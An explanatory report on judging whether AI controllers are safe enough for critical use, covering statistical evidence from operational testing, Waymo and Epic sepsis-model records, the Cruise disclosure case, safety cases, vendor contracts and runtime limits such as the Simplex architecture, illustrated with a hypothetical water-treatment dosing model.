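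Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief that engineers can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car is at least as safe as US drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

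Suppose engineers are already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, well-verified safety system backs up the AI. The least favourable prior gives a 90 per cent chance that the car is exactly that safe and a 10 per cent chance that it's only just worse than human drivers. Accidents would soon reveal a car that was much worse.

The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds very slightly. If θ is the prior confidence, p the human death rate per mile and ε the target rate, the number of miles needed is about

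n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

With 90 per cent prior confidence, the conservative method requires 69 million miles. The rule of three requires 275 million, the figure Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* for RAND, a US research organisation. At 50 per cent prior confidence, the conservative method requires 273 million miles, almost as many as the rule of three, and at 10 per cent it requires 476 million.

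The method would cut the water plant's 260-day trial to about 66 days if the model's errors were independent and engineers were 90 per cent sure that its error rate was 100 times lower than the limit. The saving depends on how well they can justify the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many earlier systems that passed the same checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They also prove that, with this kind of prior, no length of error-free operation can support a claim that the error rate is lower than the target.

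The method is also demanding once failures occur. It requires 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. A standard Bayesian analysis that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.2 billion miles.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, publishes enough data to test these ideas. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, they had about 180 injury crashes, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

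The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had no deaths over that distance, the record would fall just short of showing with 95 per cent confidence that they were at least as safe as the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, about 32 times what Waymo has driven.

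Waymo's published totals don't show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. The best human comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 cases of a driver being in a fatal crash over 222 billion miles of human driving in four Waymo areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such cases over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of having none. But if all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, its lower total could easily be luck, because such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

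Teoh and colleagues also checked the overall crash rate independently. Companies must report even trivial contacts, but human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 self-driving car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (margin of error 60 to 75 per cent). The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, and there were no fatal crashes.

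The IIHS result agrees with Waymo's 82 per cent, which is reassuring, although the IIHS team had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. The estimated reduction still depends on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and finds a 90 per cent reduction, while IIHS uses a rate of 1.27 and finds 76 per cent. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for unreported crashes and for the busier streets where its cars mostly drive, and the IIHS benchmark covers a wider urban area.

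Some of the reduction in injuries has little to do with driving skill. In the IIHS data, nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car, is just as large. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. For some kinds of crash, there are too few crashes to draw a conclusion. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent above the human rate, but that rate was based on only three crashes.

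The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than average human drivers do on surface streets in these cities, none of which gets much snow. It doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only limited miles. It also doesn't cover other companies' cars, such as Cruise's, one of which dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operation that year.

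In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Participants at a meeting of IFIP WG 10.4, an international working group on dependable computing, were more sceptical. They agreed that self-driving vehicles had not yet demonstrated reliable autonomous operation, even in restricted settings. The two views partly concern different questions, because a fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do and still not have driven enough miles to prove that its worst failures are rare enough.

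### Updates, new places and rare hazards

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to the software restarts the count, unless engineers can show why the old results still apply. Waymo's 271.3 million miles include many software versions. The company pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it relies on separate checks before each release. The total is a fair measure of the service's past performance, but weaker evidence about the next software version.

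Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record helps a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to give engineers 90 per cent confidence that it meets a very strict safety target. If they are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs another 19 million death-free miles, and if they are 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the engineers are only 80 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, but were 90 per cent confident that the old one met the target.

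The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. A water company that copied a proven dosing model to a second plant with different source water and pumps would face the same problem.

Rare hazards may not appear in the record. If a hazard occurs on average once in ten years, a one-year trial has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that can't handle 29 February, which could run without an error from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, more than 35,000 hours, and then fail the next day. In another of their examples, a counter overflows on a program's 65,536th run. At 288 decisions a day, the water plant's controller would reach that run on day 228, so the 260-day trial would catch the fault but the ten-day trial would not.

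Daniels and Tudor conclude from such cases that assigning failure rates to software is usually a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini knew this objection and replied that critics who prefer other ways of approving software still need to show that those ways lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about probability. A clean record is still good evidence about hazards common enough to have occurred during the trial, but engineers have to look for rarer ones by studying the design.

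How often people have to step in is also an imperfect measure of safety. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating a drop in takeovers by test drivers as proof that a car is safer. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. If operators at the water plant overrode the model ten times in January and once in June, the model might have improved, or the operators might have stopped checking.

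### Simulation

A simulator can run much faster than a real plant, and this helps more with slow systems than fast ones. The dosing model makes only 12 decisions an hour, so three million hours of operation contain 36 million decisions. If a computer could simulate and check ten decisions a second, it would finish in about six weeks instead of 342 years. An aircraft's flight controls process ten or more inputs every second, so the same computer would save no time.

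However, Littlewood and Strigini point out that once computers make it practical to run huge numbers of tests, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. Suppose there's a 5 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out a sensor fault that would cause a dangerous failure once every 1,000 days. That possibility alone adds an average risk of about two failures per million hours, so even 36 million error-free simulated decisions couldn't support a claim of one failure in a million hours. The company would learn more by checking the simulator against real faults than by running it for another six weeks.

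Engineers can also use simulation to test rare, dangerous situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to study on the road, but crashes caused by people can't include the mistakes that only a computer would make.

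### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI receives live data and chooses actions, but the plant records its choices without carrying them out. The water company could run the new model beside its existing controller for a year, through real storms and real sensor faults, without any risk to the town. Shadow running accumulates hours no faster than ordinary operation, so it doesn't shorten the testing time that the rule of three requires.

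The main weakness of a shadow trial, in which the model recommends doses but the existing controller sets them, is that the analyser's reading shows whether the model's dose was right only when both choose the same dose. When they differ, engineers have to estimate what the model's dose would have done. If the two agree on 97 per cent of 75,000 decisions, the evidence about the other 2,250 is indirect, and those decisions matter most in deciding whether to replace the old controller.

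Live systems can have the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model of how other road users behave.

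Shadow running can also hide errors that build up, such as letting slightly too much water out of the tank every cycle. The real controller returns the water to a normal level before each of the AI's choices, so each choice looks almost right. A simulator can reveal this drift because the AI's choices affect what happens next, so using both methods works better than using either alone.

The company should record the type of each error as well as the number of errors. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who see only the total number of failures, with missed dangers and false alarms counted together, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. For the dosing model, the company should at least log underdoses and overdoses separately, with the sensor readings behind each one, so engineers can later work out which errors had the same cause.

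After a year without failures in simulation and shadow running, the company would still have no record of the model acting alone. It could build one through confidence bootstrapping, a method that Salako and Muhammad credit to Bishop and colleagues. The operator starts with limited use, so that an early failure does little harm, and expands use as safe experience accumulates. If the company knew nothing else about the model and wanted a 90 per cent chance of no failure in the next stage, that stage could last only a ninth as long as the failure-free record so far.

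## What is a vendor's assurance worth?

A year of shadow running takes time and money, and the vendor of the dosing model may offer assurances so that the water company can skip it. The vendor could cite its own test results, its record at other plants, a safety certificate or a warranty. None of these is direct evidence of how the model will dose this plant's water.

### Four kinds of claim

| Vendor's claim | What it can show | What the buyer must still check |
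|---|---|---|
| "The model is 97 per cent accurate" | How it did on the vendor's data, under the vendor's definition of a right answer | Accuracy and calibration on the plant's own readings, under the plant's own definition |
| "It has run at 40 plants without incident" | That serious failures are uncommon at those plants, if staff there would have noticed and reported them | Whether the water, sensors, pumps and staff are similar enough |
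| "It has a safety certificate" | That an assessor judged one version of a product against one standard | Whether the certificate covers the trained model, this version and this use |
| "We guarantee it" | Who pays for a failure, and up to what limit | Everything about safety |

Certificates are most useful for parts that existing standards cover well, such as the outlet valve and its sensor. CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current international standards for AI mostly concern ordinary IT. A certificate for the controller that runs the dosing model may not cover the model.

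A warranty is mainly a promise of money, but it also gives a little evidence of what the vendor believes. Suppose the vendor charges $100,000 a year and promises to pay the full $5 million if a bad dose makes people ill. It would lose money if that happened more than once in 50 years, so it presumably expects such failures to be rarer. If the contract limits the payment to one year's fee, the warranty gives almost no evidence of how often the vendor expects failures.

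### An accuracy figure that did not transfer

Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical-records software, sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

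Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 18 per cent of all patients, but only 12 per cent of those flagged had sepsis, and it missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It did identify 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but the two sides had measured different things. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had acted.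 One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

The dosing model's vendor could make the same choice by counting a dose as right whenever it matched the operator's. A model could then score 97 per cent by copying the operators, including on days when a stuck sensor misled them.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of Epic's first model in which AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

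In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
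| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time Epic's figure held up well, but the right threshold differed greatly between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. A water company that copied another plant's threshold for letting the model act alone could make the same mistake.

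Even the good AUROCs need caveats. All four health systems had tuned the model on local data first, so the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning. At Michigan, the researchers had to leave out 30 per cent of the sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Emory's AUROC was 0.90 when each visit counted once, but 0.76 when every score counted separately.

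### A fix that the vendor called complete

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but crash records don't include cars that illegally pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. On 20 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about 19 such cases since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that software updates were in place. In one of these, a student was still in the road.

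The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo announced a voluntary recall two weeks later but said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that it had finished updating every affected car on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after that date (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these later cases, in which a car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether the school bus's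 signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A vendor's assurance that its software is fixed may therefore not cover mistakes by the people who assist it.

The inquiry does not establish that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if they had become less frequent, because that period was longer than the part of the school year before it. To tell whether they became less frequent, outsiders would need the number of incidents and the distance driven in each period. But the total count is concealed in NHTSA's public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

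The district could discover the problem without relying on Waymo. The bus in the remote-worker case carried its own cameras, including some for photographing vehicles that fail to stop. The water plant's downstream analyser gives the company a similar check on its vendor.

### What vendors can see

Vendors have a strong counterargument, which is that they see more sites and more failures than any single operator. A one-year trial at a single plant will probably miss a sensor fault that occurs about once in ten years. But if a vendor supplies 40 similar plants, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that none of them will have the fault within a year, so the vendor would probably learn of it in that time and could correct the model at every plant.

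Epic's second model supports this argument because it did better than the first at all four health systems. But outside researchers had published several of the first model's failures, so the improvement did not come only from what Epic could see across its customers.

The reply is a good reason to prefer a vendor with many customers. However, the buyer benefits only if the other plants notice their failures and report them to the vendor, and the vendor passes them on.

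### What Cruise disclosed

A vendor can also have the relevant facts and fail to pass them on. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

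Cruise (2024) later published two reviews it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent traced the dragging to the car's software, which had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so certificates for the individual parts could all have been valid.

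The next day, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its permit. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody at the briefing mentioned it. Cruise had planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions.

The two sides disagree about what the officials saw. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end. A forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

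The DMV then asked for footage from all nine cameras. On 13 October, Cruise showed officials a longer video from six cameras, without the low front views that captured the impact and dragging most clearly. When the officials objected, Cruise sent them the 45-second video the same day.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and the US Justice Department and the securities regulator opened investigations (Michigan Public, 2024).

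Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) but did not find that the company had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the original collision, but the regulator also needed to know what the car did next.

The DMV had to judge the car from footage that Cruise chose and presented. If it had received the full recordings directly, it wouldn't have mattered which video Cruise played or whether the connection failed. To explain why the car moved, the DMV would also have needed the software's record of a side collision.

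The water company needs the equivalent data for its dosing model: time-stamped sensor readings, the model's version and confidence score, the dose the model requested and the dose the pump delivered. The company should store this data where the vendor can't alter it. A monthly statement that there were "no incidents" would leave the vendor to decide what counts as an incident.

### How a safety case works

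A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument is needed because raw data don't show this by themselves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. They point out that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers must break it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

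They also record "defeaters", which are reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it.

For the water plant, the main claim might be that the model can change the dose by up to five per cent per cycle while the tank is at least half full, and that dangerous water will reach the town less than once in 1,000 years. The argument is that dangerous water would reach the town only if there were both a long run of bad doses and a failure of the outlet valve. The table lists the supporting claims, with invented evidence.

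| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs of bad doses begin less than once in 13 years | One year without such a run at each of 40 similar plants | Staff may have missed or not reported some; few of the plants have a spring thaw |
| The outlet valve fails less than once in 100 attempts | 300 successful tests | The tests may have been easier than a real emergency |
| The model and the valve don't fail together | Separate sensors and wiring, checked on site | The same dirt could foul both sensors |

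The first figure comes from the rule of three, by which 40 years of combined operation without a failure give an upper bound of 3/40 a year, or about one failure every 13 years. At that rate, if the valve stops 99 out of 100 of these runs, dangerous water gets out about once in 1,300 years. If the only evidence were the plant's own year without a failure, the bound would be three runs a year, and dangerous water could get out about once in 33 years.

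Most of the case therefore depends on the vendor's record at other plants. If one layer of dirt can disable both sensors, the valve may give no protection, and the 1,300 years could fall to 13. The company would do well to inspect the sensors before it spends more on testing the model.

Critics object that a safety case can rationalise a decision that managers have already made. Its writers usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for hazards. Cruise's response to the crash shows how this can happen. One executive was eager to release what he called an "exonerating video". The evidence that a human driver had caused the first collision was sound, but it didn't show whether the Cruise car had behaved safely.

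Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt. They suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They also invited outside experts to workshops to look for defeaters in their own templates. They acknowledge that combining doubts into an overall level of confidence is still a research topic, and that engineers often have to rely on judgement.

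The criticism is serious, but it applies at least as much to decisions nobody has written down. A written case lets a critic find the weak step, such as the claim about separate sensors. The water company can make rationalisation harder by setting its limits before it sees the trial results, and by assigning the counter-case to someone who has nothing to lose if the project stops.

### How independent is the assessor?

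An independent assessor checks the vendor's evidence against the original records, looks for hazards the vendor left out, and tests whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. To review the crash, Exponent inspected the car, replayed its recorded data, examined Cruise's analysis and questioned its engineers. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors.

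A paid assessor can still reach an unwelcome conclusion. Cruise paid for both reviews, yet Quinn Emanuel blamed the company's poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

But the reviews had limits. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, so its account of the disputed briefing relies mainly on Cruise's employees and documents. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were complete. Neither firm assessed whether Cruise's cars were safe in general. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors' own.

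The water company should therefore read the scope of an assessor's report before its conclusions. It should also hire the assessor directly and let the assessor choose which days of raw data to examine. Since the company may want a favourable answer as much as the vendor does, the assessor should be free to send the full report to the regulator.

### What to put in the contract

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 lists terms that operators should demand from vendors, starting with disclosure. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to require vendors to describe all AI features explicitly, list the software components and disclose where the models run.

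The agencies also want vendors to tell customers about any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Each buyer would then learn something from the vendor's experience with other customers. But a vendor could dispute what counts as "any indication", so the water company could require notice within 24 hours of any unexplained run of bad doses at any customer's plant.

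Finally, the contract should state when AI features can be turned on or off, and let the operator do it. Austin's school district had no such control over Waymo's cars and could only demand that the company stop. At the water plant, being able to turn the AI off would help only if the plant still had another way to set the dose and staff who knew how to use it.

The agencies recommend logging AI decisions for later investigation, but their list of vendor terms doesn't include a right to the raw logs. After the Cruise case, a buyer has good reason to add that right. The guidance is voluntary, so a vendor can refuse any of these terms, and a small water company may have little power to insist. The company can still treat a refusal as a reason to give the model less authority.

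### Who is liable when an assurance fails

Liability depends on the country, the contract and what each party did and knew. In many legal systems, people made ill by the water could sue the water company for negligence and the vendor if its product was defective. A warranty may let the company recover money from the vendor, but it generally can't take away the rights of residents who never signed it. The regulator may also hold the company responsible, whatever the vendor promised.

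Cruise both built and ran its cars, so it could not pass the blame to a supplier. The water plant might involve a model vendor, a sensor manufacturer, a contractor who connected the two and the company that runs them. If a sensor sticks and the model underdoses, each could blame another. CISA advises operators to define everyone's responsibilities in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident. The contract should name who calibrates the chlorine sensor, who watches it for drift and who must stop the model when the sensor's readings look wrong.

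Disclosure can also change who is at fault. A vendor that knew of a dangerous error and kept quiet would be in a much worse position than one that had warned its customers. But if the water company leaves the model running after a warning, it will find it hard to blame the vendor.

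## Can limits around an AI controller make it safe to let it act?

If neither the operating record nor the vendor's assurances show that the dosing model is safe, the water company can try to make the model's mistakes harmless by setting limits that hold whatever the model does. The company would then verify the limits instead of the model.

Suppose the model starts a long run of dangerous doses five times a year. A separate chlorine analyser misses one run in 100, and the outlet valve fails to contain one in 100 of the runs that get past the analyser. Dangerous water then reaches the town about once every 2,000 years. By the rule of three, 300 tests of each device without a failure would support these failure rates, and the company could complete them within a year. The company would need 6,000 years without a dangerous run to show from the model's record alone that it starts one less than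 once every 2,000 years.

The model still has to be fairly good. If it started a dangerous run every day, the same two devices would fail to stop one about every 27 years. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) likewise warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such limits don't remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

### How the Simplex architecture works

Runtime assurance lets a simple, verified monitor overrule a complex controller during operation. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces to work by Seto and Sha. Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update control software while the equipment was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

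The design has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller, a monitor and a switch. In one common form, they repeat four steps many times a second or every few minutes, depending on the equipment:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the equipment after that action.
3. Starting from the predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup controller and checks that it could bring the equipment to a safe condition without crossing a limit on the way.
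4. If the check succeeds, the switch lets the action through. If it fails, the backup takes over.

Every action that passes this check leaves the equipment in a state from which the backup can recover. If the next proposal fails the check, the backup takes over from that state. So if the equipment starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are accurate, no proposal from the complex controller can put it in an unrecoverable one.

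This proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. Updating the dosing model would restart the count of error-free operation, but the proof about the limits would still hold.

The proof depends on a mathematical model of the equipment, so it fails if the real equipment behaves too differently from the model. Engineers can allow for this by requiring the backup to recover under the worst disturbance they expect, such as the strongest likely wind. The monitor then intervenes earlier.

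The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design. They propose a version that can retrain a neural network after a mistake and let it resume control. Returning control as soon as the danger passes can make the two controllers alternate rapidly and wear out the machinery. At the water plant, a model with a stuck sensor would also repeat its mistake each time it regained control, so the backup should keep control until someone has inspected the sensor.

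### Switching while recovery is still possible

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that satisfy a safety limit now from states in which the equipment can go on satisfying it. A car at distance d from a wall, with braking deceleration a, can stop in time only if its speed is no more than

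√(2ad).

A car travelling at 100 miles an hour needs about 125 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 8 m/s². A monitor that waited until the car was closer to the wall than that would switch to a backup too late to prevent a crash.

Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, applies the same reasoning to a warehouse robot. Or runs a company in this field, STATE16, and so has a commercial interest in the argument that robots need such checks, but the calculation is easy to verify. The distance the robot needs is

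d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is its speed, τ is the delay before it starts to brake, a is its braking deceleration and m is a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs

0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres.

If a pallet obstructs the robot's view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, the monitor has to block the move. The formula doesn't include the planner's confidence, so a score of 99.99 per cent makes no difference. The monitor could still allow a slower speed, because at 1.04 m/s the robot needs just under 0.8 metres.

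Without the margin, the robot would need 0.75 metres and would probably stop just in time. The margin covers errors in the other numbers. For example, if a wet floor reduced the braking to 1.2 m/s², the robot would travel 0.9 metres before it stopped.

### Limits on each action

Some limits adjust the AI's output without switching to a different controller. A clamp replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it, and a rate limit does the same for the change from one action to the next. Both are a few lines of code, so engineers can test them almost completely. But neither accounts for the state of the equipment or its surroundings. A clamp that limits a robot to 1.2 m/s allows that speed both in an empty aisle and half a metre from a person.

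A control barrier function makes the limit depend on how close the equipment is to danger. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the equipment is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. An action is acceptable if

ḣ(s, a) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

Here s is the state of the equipment, a is the action, ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The condition allows the safety margin to shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

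Suppose the treated water must contain at least 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, so h is the chlorine level minus 0.5, and engineers set α(h) to 0.4h per hour. When the chlorine level is 0.75, the model may let it fall by at most 0.10 an hour. That limit shrinks to 0.02 an hour at a level of 0.55 and to zero at 0.5.

When a requested action breaks the condition, a safety filter calculates the closest action that satisfies it. The correction is usually smaller and smoother than a switch to a backup. However, finding a suitable h can be hard. For the car, the function 2ad − v² works because it includes the speed, which braking changes immediately. The distance to the wall isn't enough by itself, because braking doesn't affect it right away. Engineers also need an accurate formula for how each action changes h.

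### Limits at the water plant

Suppose the safe range is 0.5 to 1.0 milligrams per litre and the water normally uses up 0.75 before it reaches the analyser. The usual dose of 1.5 then leaves 0.75, in the middle of the range. The company gives the model three limits.

| Limit | Illustrative setting | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose cap | Between 1.0 and 2.5 mg per litre | A dose ten times too high | A dose of 1.0 on an ordinary day, which leaves too little chlorine |
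| Rate limit | At most 0.02 mg per litre each cycle | Sudden changes | Slow drift |
| Separate analyser | Restores a fixed dose of 1.5 if it reads below 0.65 or above 0.85 | Slow drift in ordinary water | Conditions in which 1.5 is the wrong dose |

The rate limit has to be strict because the analyser is half an hour downstream. By the time a low reading appears, the model has set six more doses. If it could cut each one by five per cent, the limit suggested earlier, it could lower the dose by 0.4 milligrams in that half-hour and leave the water at 0.35 before the analyser detected anything. With a limit of 0.02 milligrams per cycle, it can lower the dose by only 0.12 milligrams in the same time.

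Suppose the model's own sensor sticks at a high reading, and the model keeps lowering the dose. After 25 minutes the freshly dosed water is down to 0.65. The analyser detects this half an hour later and restores the fixed dose. By then the lowest level in the water is 0.53, still in the safe range. Like the robot's stopping distance, the margin between 0.65 and 0.5 allows for the delay before the safeguard takes effect.

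These settings work only while the fixed dose is right. If a storm washes organic matter into the river and the water suddenly uses up 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the right dose is about 2.25. The rate limit stops the model from raising the dose that far in less than three hours. The analyser then detects too little chlorine and restores the fixed dose of 1.5, which leaves no chlorine in the water.

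The outlet valve therefore has to remain an independent safety function. The company could also store a second fixed dose for cloudy water, with a separate cloudiness meter to select it. But this would make the limits more complicated and harder to verify, and they would start to do the job the company bought the model for.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a complex controller with runtime assurance if simple rules can set the dose well enough in all conditions. They note that the extra hardware and software cost money, can fail and give attackers more to target.

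### AI controllers in working plants

The best-documented industrial example is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR and later to ENEOS Materials. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller made by Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, ran part of a distillation column for 35 days. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The AI set two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers hadn't managed this, so operators had set the valves by hand.

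The companies increased the AI's authority in stages. The AI first learned in a simulator, and engineers checked what it would have done during past problems at the plant. Operators then entered its recommendations by hand before it controlled the valves directly. The plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown devices, and staff had a plan for an AI malfunction. In a joint report with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) said that the column made only saleable product and needed essentially no human intervention.

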